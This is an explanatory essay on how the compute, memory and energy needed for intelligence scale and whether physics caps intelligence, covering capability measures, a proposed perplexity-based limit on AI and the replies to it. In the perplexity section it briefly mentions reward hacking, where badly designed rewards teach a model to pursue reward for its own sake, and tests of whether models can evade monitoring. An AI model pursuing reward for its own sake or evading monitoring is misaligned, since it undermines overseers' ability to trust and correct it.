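# How much compute, memory and energy a level of intelligence needs, and whether physics limits intelligence

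## The question and the quantities in it

Every system that thinks, whether a brain or a computer program, performs operations, stores information, uses energy and takes time. Computer science, neuroscience and physics all study how much of each a given level of intelligence requires. The answer bears on whether the laws of physics limit how intelligent anything can become.

Any civilisation has finite resources within reach, so there is certainly a ceiling on computation, but it is far above today's level. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, estimates that better chips could add about six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) before they reach the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. Making more chips could add about five more orders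 if they were powered by the sunlight falling on the Earth, or about fourteen if they were powered by the sun's entire output. Together, these gains would allow between 10^11 and 10^20 times the computation of today's AI chips. Forethought has limited confidence in these figures, but even if they are a thousand times too high, computation could still grow by a factor of at least 10^8.

This does not mean that a machine could be 10^11 times as intelligent as today's, or even twice as intelligent. The power a car needs to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so an engine a thousand times as powerful would drive the car only about ten times as fast. Predicting how intelligent a machine could be likewise requires knowing how quickly the resources it needs rise with its intelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list the best-understood limits on any intelligent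 system, including the speed of light and the energy needed for computation, in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind. They concede that the list gives little help in predicting whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is achievable.

### Two curves

We still need to know how many more resources each further step in ability requires. The requirement curve shows this by plotting the smallest amount of resources that suffices for each level of ability. With ability on the horizontal axis and resources on the vertical axis, the curve never falls, because whatever suffices for a higher level also suffices for a lower one. A horizontal line marks the physical budget, which is the most computation that the laws of physics and the available energy allow. The curve meets this line at the highest level of ability that anything in the physical world could reach.

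How far to the right that point lies depends on how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence comes in numbered levels and that each level needs a fixed multiple of the resources of the one below. If resources can grow by 20 orders of magnitude, a multiple of two allows 66 further levels, a multiple of ten allows 20, and a multiple of a thousand allows six. If they can grow by only 11 orders, the same multiples allow 36, 11 and three. The first limit is a billion times the second, yet with a multiple of a thousand it allows only three more levels. Those three levels would be a large gain if the distance from an average adult to the best human minds were one level, but a barely noticeable one if it were ten.

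The curve could also turn vertical before it reaches the line. Ability would then stop at that level regardless of the resources used, and the physical budget would not be the limit.

Experiments usually produce this graph with the axes swapped. An engineer increases a system's resources and records how well it performs, which gives a capability curve, with resources along the bottom and ability up the side. The swap causes confusion because a steep requirement curve becomes a nearly flat capability curve. A capability curve also describes one particular system or method, whereas the requirement curve describes the best possible method, which may be one nobody has found. A working system therefore proves only that its level of ability needs no more resources than that system used. The true requirement may be far lower, and measuring existing machines cannot rule that out.

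### Compute and its present scale

The resource AI researchers count most often is compute, the amount of calculation a job takes. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. A job also uses memory, energy and time, which do not always increase in proportion to the number of operations.

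A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and developers spend training compute to find good values for them. For a language model this begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it, models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants at this later stage. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

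A developer uses training compute once per model, and the model then uses test-time compute each time it works on a task. The amount of test-time compute can vary a great deal, because the model may answer immediately, write out a long chain of reasoning first, or produce many attempts and keep the best. A user can also run more copies at the same time. Genewein and colleagues note that copying a system does not make any single copy more intelligent, though a large organisation of copies may collectively be much more intelligent.

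Developers seldom publish their training figures, so most of the known ones are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the field, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A person doing one sum a second would need more than a billion times the age of the universe to do that many. Good models can take much less compute. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, includes a disclosure by Kaplan that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP, many of them far under. Training compute also doesn't always rise from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than the older GPT-4.5, because the company had shifted its effort to the stages after pretraining, where extra compute brought better returns.

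Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, not including cooling. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's figures are estimates too, usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4. Ranking the sites by computing capacity gives a different order, because chips differ in how much they calculate per watt. Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, but less power, about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

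### Factors of ten

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, and roughly 10,000-fold in all. On an ordinary graph ten centimetres tall, the 2020 training run would be a hundredth of a millimetre above the baseline, and the last year's growth would take up four fifths of the height. Researchers therefore plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal factors. The step from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP is as long as the step from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second adds a thousand times as many operations. Growth by a constant factor is a straight line on such an axis, and fivefold growth a year is a rise of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

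Graphs of ability against compute often put compute on a logarithmic axis and ability on a linear one. A straight line on such a graph means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability. The tenth of these increases takes a billion times as much additional compute as the first, even though the line looks like steady progress.

Better methods add to the growth from hardware because they reach the same result with fewer operations. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, a program that set a new standard in image recognition in 2012. The compute needed to train a model that matches it has since fallen by about a factor of three a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, which is the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying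 factors of 1.5 for more computation per dollar, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. Each factor is uncertain, and they cite another estimate that puts the gain from algorithms alone at six.

Methods matter this much because raw calculation is a poor way to solve most problems. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search, which tries possibilities one after another, fails on almost everything except toy problems, however much compute it gets. Even in chess, the big gains came from better judgement about which possibilities to examine.

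Effective compute includes gains from software, so it does not measure physical limits alone. Forethought counts twelve orders of magnitude of possible software improvement, which brings its totals to 23 orders on Earth and 32 with the whole output of the sun. The software estimate compares a hypothetical future model trained with 10^29 FLOP to a human brain, which uses about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. If each operation is worth the same in both, the model's training could be five orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought adds four to ten more because brains and schooling also fall short of the best possible, then takes the middle of the resulting range of nine to fifteen.

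Those twelve orders of magnitude don't raise the physical budget. The requirement curve is already based on the best possible method, so better software only brings real systems closer to the curve. Comparing all 32 orders with a requirement curve in physical compute therefore counts the software gains twice.

### Superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. This is much stricter than the common, loose use of the word for anything cleverer than a human. It excludes programs like AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is well below superintelligence. A system that performed at expert level on all tasks, but no higher, would fall somewhere between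 the two.

To make the bar more concrete, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They fix the technology at 2010 because people with better tools can do more, which would keep moving the human standard, and because a group with no restriction on its tools could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem. They also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improved its results, but set that definition aside, partly because it could raise the bar considerably.

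Under this definition, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working together, in which case its compute, memory and energy needs include those of every copy. The definition also sets a threshold, which is one point on the horizontal axis of the sketch, but it doesn't specify how far that point is from the human level or how far the axis extends beyond it. Genewein and colleagues base the idea that such an axis exists on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's success over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

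The claim that physics limits superintelligence can mean two things. It may mean that the requirement curve crosses the physical budget below the threshold, so nobody could ever build such a system. Or it may mean that the curve crosses the budget above the threshold, so superintelligence is possible but has a maximum. The second claim is much weaker and is compatible with machines that far exceed every human institution.

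### How fast, and how far

Genewein and colleagues separate how intelligent machines can become in principle from how quickly they will get there. The steepness of the curve matters to both. On speed, they say progress will be slow if it takes "exponentially increasing effective compute to keep up linear growth in new capabilities". If capabilities instead "grow proportionally with effective compute", they will grow exponentially, as effective compute has done. Suppose effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for a decade. Ability would rise by ten levels if each level needs ten times the compute of the last, but ten-billion-fold if ability is proportional to compute. Genewein and colleagues allow for anything in between, and think it impossible to give a definitive answer.

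Calling progress "slow" here assumes that each level is small, since ten levels in ten years would not be slow if each were large. The word also applies only while compute is still growing. Once a civilisation can no longer multiply its resources by ten, the steep curve nearly halts progress, whereas if ability grew in proportion to resources, doubling them would still double ability.

The recent record does not clearly favour either alternative. Genewein and colleagues take the rapid rise of scores across many AI tests as a sign that capabilities have lately grown faster than linearly over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number, looks more like the first alternative. According to Epoch AI, its leading score has risen in a straight line since late 2024, by about 14 points a year. Training compute kept multiplying over that period, but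 methods and test-time compute also changed, so the trend does not isolate the effect of training compute. Test scores are also an imperfect measure of intelligence, because they stop at 100 per cent even if ability keeps growing, and 14 points near the top of an index may not represent the same amount of intelligence as 14 points near the bottom.

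## What a level of intelligence could mean

Drawing the requirement curve requires deciding what the marks on the ability axis mean. The simplest scales only put things in order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps also mean equal differences, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, which gives "twice as much" a meaning. Celsius has no true zero, because its zero is the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

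Any statement about the curve's steepness needs at least an interval scale. Suppose each level needs ten times as much compute as the one before, so that level n needs 10^n units. If level n is renamed level 10^n, the same facts give a straight line, with compute proportional to level. If the scale has a maximum, such as 100, the curve has to end there too.

### Success in every environment

The most general yardstick is the Legg–Hutter score, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments:

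Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has observed so far. An environment μ, such as a maze or a game of chess, is anything that takes in actions, returns observations and rewards, and could be simulated by a computer program. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and the total, Υ, is the agent's score.

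The weights add up to no more than one, so the score has a maximum. An ideal agent would reach it, although no computer could run that agent. Equal steps in the score are equal gains in weighted reward, so this is an interval scale by construction. Whether they are also equal gains in intelligence depends on the weights, which heavily favour simple environments. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can add at most 2^−1000 to the score, so an agent could master one very hard task and its score would hardly change. K also depends on the choice of programming language, and no program can calculate it for every environment, so nobody can work out a score exactly. The formula also leaves out the resources an agent uses, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills.

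### The odds of winning

Games offer something people can actually measure. The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are the players' ratings

Equal steps in Elo multiply the odds of winning by equal factors. A lead of 100 points gives a 64 per cent chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or masters, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

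An Elo rating is the logarithm of a quantity called Bradley–Terry strength. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares strength to lottery tickets. Each player holds as many tickets as they have strength, and a single draw decides the game. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses, so strength is a ratio scale. Three players rated 2,000, 2,400 and 2,800 have strengths in the proportion 1, 10 and 100. The two gaps are equal in Elo, but the upper gap is ten times the lower one in strength, and both scales describe the same games equally well.

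Neither scale has a built-in maximum. Perfect play may set one in a particular game, though draws make that maximum less clear. In an essay on AI measurement, Lewis (2026, *General capability*) gives the example of the best chess engines, which never lose to a human. Taken literally, that record makes them infinitely stronger than any human, but most people would hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess. They never lose partly just because they don't make clear mistakes.

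The odds of winning are a good measure of skill at a game because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it, which is not true of most skills. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, their odds of a right answer are 3:2 and 2:3, and the ratio of their strengths is 9 to 4. As Lewis points out, this does not make the first pupil 2.25 times as good at mathematics. The odds also depend on the contest. Suppose Alice is 10 per cent more productive than Bob. A recruiter who can detect differences of 1 per cent will almost always hire Alice, but one who can only detect differences of 50 per cent will often hire Bob. Alice's rating therefore depends on the recruiter, even though her work is the same.

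### Rank among people

IQ is a person's rank turned into a number. The makers of a classical test put the raw scores of a large sample in order, then assign numbers so that they follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 scored higher than about 84 per cent of people, and someone with an IQ of 130 scored higher than about 98 per cent. IQ is useful because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and because it predicts school results and job performance moderately well. But the even spacing comes from the bell curve, and Lewis notes that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the makers of the scale stipulated it.

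IQ is even less suited to minds above the human range, because it converts a person's rank in the population into a score. The top-ranked of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. Any higher number for a system that outscored all of them would be a guess about how the bell curve would continue if there were more people.

### Many tests combined

A single AI test, or benchmark, can only distinguish between models that score well above zero and well below 100 per cent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale covering about 200 models.

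They use item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams. It assigns each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a slope of one, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent, so three units separate them. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the whole table of real scores. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

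The resulting scale has no top, as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks. Its zero and its units are arbitrary. According to Lewis, an early version gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7, and the current one gives it 150. The intervals seem more meaningful, though they depend on the choice of a logistic curve. A clipped straight line fits the data about equally well and spaces the models a little differently. The formula also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

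### The length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability in human time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50 per cent. METR also reports the task length for an 80 per cent chance of success, which is shorter.

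This scale has a true zero and no top, and its units are easy to understand. But taking it literally as a measure of ability leads to odd conclusions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. By that measure, as Lewis observes, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the 80 per cent horizon, the update was only about 40 per cent as large as all previous progress, which is still hard to believe.

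Lewis suggests that the explanation lies in people rather than in AI. The time someone needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with how far its difficulty exceeds their ability. A child who hasn't learned the times tables may take many times as long over a sum as an adult, though the adult isn't many times cleverer. METR found that its own engineers did some tasks about ten times faster than the outsiders it had hired to time them. If difficulty works this way, the logarithm of the horizon is a more natural scale than the horizon itself, and exponential growth in horizons is steady growth in ability. The raw results fit this reading, since each additional six percentage points of tasks solved goes with roughly one doubling of the horizon.

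### Predicting text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its prediction error, called loss or log-perplexity, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. Undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.7, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

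Lower loss is better, but loss cannot fall below zero. The actual minimum is above zero because no one can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows what it is. Equal reductions in loss also have no obvious meaning for ability, much as cutting a tenth of a second from someone's reaction time doesn't make them a fixed amount cleverer.

Even so, OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity to set limits on AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He describes modern AI as mostly a matter of training a better and better predictor on a huge body of text, and argues that tracking this progress is the key to understanding advances in AI. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives figures from tests on OpenAI's own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model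 at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross certain levels until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, broadened this into a call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

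How much OpenAI's models seem to have improved depends on the measure. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity, although GPT-5.2 is far more useful. The gain in usefulness came from the training after pretraining and from letting models reason at length.

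Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published his own company's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and objected to using it as the basis for a limit. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, his main evidence compares loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. These are the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
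|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three models with nearly equal loss differ by 22 points on the index, and GPT-4.5, which has the best loss of the four, scores 12 points below o3. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, since reinforcement learning can add much ability without changing the loss. According to IT之家, he also warned that developers could game the loss figure, and that a cap might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue reward for its own sake.

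The doubts about intervals all apply to the index, but the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 depends only on order. Stretching or squeezing a scale never changes the order of the items on it, so no such adjustment can make two scales agree if they rank the same models differently. Perplexity and the index measure different things. Pachocki's essay lists much of this among the weaknesses of perplexity, including that chain-of-thought reasoning raises ability without lowering perplexity and that developers test on different data. Kaplan would use an index score alongside direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

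In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much ability perplexity misses. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, the index score at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent as fast) as the score of the best such models. If the same held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is not sure of, a cap on perplexity alone could at most halve the speed of progress.

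### Why none of them is an interval scale of ability

Lewis argues that all these measures fail for the same reason. A test result has to reflect accurately whatever the test measures, and what the test measures has to be the ability we care about. Both links only need to be fairly good to rank two systems, but they need to be almost exact to say how much better one system is, and for intelligence they are not. For example, running speed is a ratio scale and faster footballers are better on the whole, but nobody would measure footballing ability in metres per second.

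The choice of scale can make progress appear to speed up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years it covers as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024. Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could explain both results. Around the same time, models trained to reason arrived, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which suit such models. The newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. METR's collection similarly joins a set of short software tasks to a set of longer ones at about the point where the trend bends. The same rate of improvement could therefore look faster once models reached the newer tests. This evidence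 is far from conclusive, as Lewis says, because a real acceleration would produce the same pattern.

An interval scale of intelligence might still be possible. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree slightly because the liquids expand differently, and physicists arrived at a true temperature scale only after long work on theory and instruments together. Lewis thinks AI could follow that path but doubts it will happen soon. Until then, Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because it at least expresses the value of a better model in units people care about. But prices also depend on competition, habits and how quickly businesses adapt, so they can't serve as the measure of intelligence on a curve about physical limits.

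### One ability, with and without a top

Fogelson and colleagues show that the same ability can have a maximum on one scale and none on another. They ask whether a developer with a fixed budget can keep up with one whose spending keeps growing. They assume that better chips and methods help both, so effective compute grows exponentially for both, but at different rates. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers closes in the long run and "mighty" if it never does.

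Every measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers approach the maximum and the gap between them shrinks toward zero, though it may widen for years first. For a measure without a maximum, whether the gap closes depends on how fast the measure rises with compute. Suppose one developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the other's threefold. If ability rises by one level for every tenfold increase, the leader gains a level a year and the follower about half a level, so the gap keeps growing. The boundary between gaps that grow and gaps that close is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by the same amount each time compute is squared, say from 10^13 to 10^26. On that measure the gap settles at a constant size, and on any slower one it closes, given some mild conditions on how smoothly the measure grows.

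A task made of many steps shows how the two kinds of measure relate. Suppose a system errs on 1 per cent of steps, independently each time, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The longest task it completes half the time has log(0.5)/log(0.99) steps, or about 69. The table shows what happens as the error rate halves repeatedly.

| Error per step | Success on a 100-step task | Task length completed half the time |
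|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps |
| 0.125% | 88% | 554 steps |
| 0.0625% | 94% | 1,109 steps |

In the middle column, progress slows with each halving of the error rate, from 24 percentage points to 17, 10 and 6, and the score can never pass 100 per cent. In the right-hand column, progress doubles every time and has no limit, although the system is the same. The size of the first improvement also depends on the test. Going from 1 per cent errors to 0.5 per cent raises success on a 10-step task from 90 to 95 per cent, while on a 1,000-step task it multiplies a tiny chance of success by about 150. These figures assume that errors are independent and fatal, but real systems can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which would change the numbers.

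Which column matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each stretch to be right, so the benefit stops growing once the agent is right 100 per cent of the time. The other wants to hand over the longest job possible, and keeps gaining from better models. The choice of measure also affects claims that intelligence levels off. On a scale that ends at 100 per cent, the requirement curve turns vertical there by construction, which alone doesn't show whether the system could keep improving at longer tasks.

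### What survives a change of scale

Some facts about the curve do not depend on the numbers used to label the levels. Changing those numbers without changing the order of the levels leaves the ranking of systems the same, although two different tests may rank the systems differently.

The resources needed for a specific task are also well defined without a scale of ability. For example, the energy a computer needs to prove a given theorem, or to win half its games against a given chess program, can be stated in joules. The ratio between the energy needed for two such tasks is well defined too, as is whether a task can be done at all, either with unlimited resources or with those physically available.

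Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence mostly passes this test, because it compares a system with large groups of human experts on actual tasks. Whether physics allows such a system therefore does not depend on a scale of intelligence. To say how far beyond it a mind could go, we would have to name harder tasks and work out how much compute, memory and energy each would need.

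## Counting the compute, memory, energy and time that a level needs

To measure the resources a task needs, we have to decide what counts as success and then find the smallest amount that achieves it. METR defines this formally in a July 2026 note on ways of measuring AI agents. Let s(x) be the score a system gets after using an amount x of money, tokens or time. The amount needed for a target score is the smallest x at which s(x) reaches the target, or infinity if no x does.

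Most AI tests instead fix the budget and report the score. Suppose system A scores 60 with $1 and 62 with $1,000, while system B scores 40 with $1 and 90 with $1,000. Which system looks better depends on the budget. B can reach a target of 80 at a finite cost and A can't reach it at any cost, but testing at only one of these budgets would not show this. METR considers a fixed budget good enough when scores flatten early, but not when they keep rising with spending.

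The requirement curve should use the fixed-target version, because that version gives the minimum resources needed to reach each level. METR adds that x should include everything the work consumes, such as the cost of running experiments as well as the model.

### Repeated attempts

Many systems succeed only some of the time. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate the expected cost of one correct answer as

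cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt succeeds

If each attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1 per cent of the time, a success takes 100 attempts on average, so the expected cost is $200. A hundred attempts give only a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a 95 per cent chance takes 299 attempts, or about $600.

The formula works only if someone can recognise the correct answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, but the total should include the cost of checking. If each check costs $3, the expected cost in the example rises from $200 to $500. Without a check, the buyer can't tell which of the hundred answers is right. METR quotes a finding by Brown and colleagues that common ways of choosing among unchecked answers, such as majority voting, stop helping after several hundred samples.

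The formula also assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. METR's note quotes results for AlphaCode, a program that writes code, which solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15 per cent with 1,000 tries and over 30 per cent with a million. If every problem had the same chance per try, 15 per cent after 1,000 tries would imply a chance of about one in 6,000, and a million tries would solve practically all of them. Some problems must therefore have been far harder for AlphaCode than others, and perhaps impossible. Similarly, a system that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts across 100 tasks may always solve one task and never solve the other 99. If each attempt costs $2, the formula gives $200 per task, but the actual cost is $2 for the one task and infinite for the rest.

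A run of failures also doesn't prove that a system would need infinite resources to succeed. A system with a one-in-1,000 chance of success on each attempt will fail 100 times in a row about 90 per cent of the time.

### One system, the best known method and the best possible one

Different systems are cheapest for different tasks. Erol and colleagues compared ten language models, allowing a human expert to take over wherever that was cheaper. On adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.00005 per problem and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about $0.02, 400 times as much. On problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, Llama-3.1-8B cost $15.33 per problem and OpenAI's o3-mini cost $2.03.

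The best known cost of a task is the lowest among all available systems and people. It can only fall as new methods appear, since the old ones remain available. Erol and colleagues found that this cost halved every few months for complex mathematical problems between May 2024 and February 2025.

The requirement curve depends on the least resources that any possible method would need, which can be far less than the best known method needs. A recent example involves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. About 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of studies rely on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Root.cz's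 *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, with a proof checked by computer. The algorithm reduced the best known time for very large instances, but the least possible time did not change.

Nobody can directly calculate the minimum resources a level of intelligence needs, because that would mean ruling out every program that uses fewer, including ones nobody has thought of. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that mathematicians cannot yet prove even P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved efficiently. He sees little hope at present of proving how much time or memory a program needs to hold a human conversation.

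### Compute

More training compute can often make up for less test-time compute, and the reverse, as experiments with the board game Hex have shown. Suppose one model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^18 FLOP per task, and another gets equal results with 10^26 FLOP to train and 10^17 per task. The second uses an extra 9 × 10^25 FLOP in training and saves 9 × 10^17 on every task, so it uses less compute in total after 100 million tasks.

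The way to reach a level with the least total compute therefore depends on how often people will use the model. A developer with a single problem to solve would do best to train less and let the model think longer, but for a service with a billion users, heavy training saves more compute than it uses.

### Memory

A system needs memory to store learned information and more to keep track of its current task. A language model with a trillion parameters of one byte each needs a terabyte just to store them. The hardware must also move the parameters from memory to the processors. If the model uses every parameter for each token and the hardware reads four terabytes a second, no single user can get more than four tokens a second, however fast the processors multiply. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a machine can read its memory, often limits its speed.

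Memory can replace calculation. Schoolchildren memorise a times table of 100 entries and use it to work out larger products. A table of all products of two 20-digit numbers would have about 10^40 entries, whereas long multiplication needs only about 400 lookups in the small table.

Calculation can also take the place of memory, and the sharpest known result on this is a theorem by the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that a computation of t steps never needs more memory than about

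√(t × log t)

The theorem applies to multitape Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on several tapes, one cell at a time. The best earlier bound, from the 1970s, was t / log t. For a computation of a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the earlier bound is 25 billion units of memory and Williams's is about six million.

The proof cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. The machine can move at most b cells in b steps, so each block depends on only a few stretches of tape, each about b cells long, that earlier blocks wrote. Tracing these dependencies back from the last block gives a tree up to t/b levels deep. Evaluating the tree one branch at a time, with b bits stored at every level, would take b × t/b = t bits and save no memory. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz published a method that uses one workspace of about b bits for all the levels.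 It adds new intermediate results to the data already there and removes them later, so each level needs only about log b bits of its own. The total is roughly b + (t/b) × log b, which is smallest when b is about √(t × log t).

Saving this much memory takes an enormous amount of time. The method recalculates the same blocks again and again, and the work inside a single block grows exponentially with b. As Lance Fortnow writes in *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, in Communications of the ACM, "You can reuse space (memory) but you can't reuse time." For the trillion-step computation, the number of steps the method would take has more than a million digits. Williams leaves open whether it is possible to save less memory but take less time.

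The bound covers the memory a machine writes to, but not the input it reads, so a model's stored parameters would still take up as much room. Williams could extend the result to ordinary computers, which can jump to any memory address at any moment, only when the order of the jumps is known in advance. A standard neural network mostly meets this condition, because it does the same multiplications in the same order whatever text it reads. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, proved a matching bound for circuits, which are fixed networks of simple operations. A circuit with s operations needs only about √(s × log s) of working memory. The saving so far is much smaller for machines that use randomness or quantum effects. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) gives a bound of t / √(log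 t), or about 160 billion units for a trillion steps.

Williams's theorem also gives a lower bound on time, which is rare: some problems solvable with n bits of memory need at least nearly n² steps on a multitape machine, whatever the program. Most researchers believe the true minimum for such problems grows faster than any fixed power of n, but nobody has proved it.

### Energy

The simplest way to estimate energy is to multiply the number of operations by the energy each one takes. At a trillion operations per joule, roughly the rated efficiency of an Nvidia H100 chip, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^14 joules, or 28 gigawatt-hours. Real runs take more, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and moving the data and cooling the building also use power. Better chips reduce the energy per operation, but Landauer's limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release,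 sets a minimum for ordinary computing.

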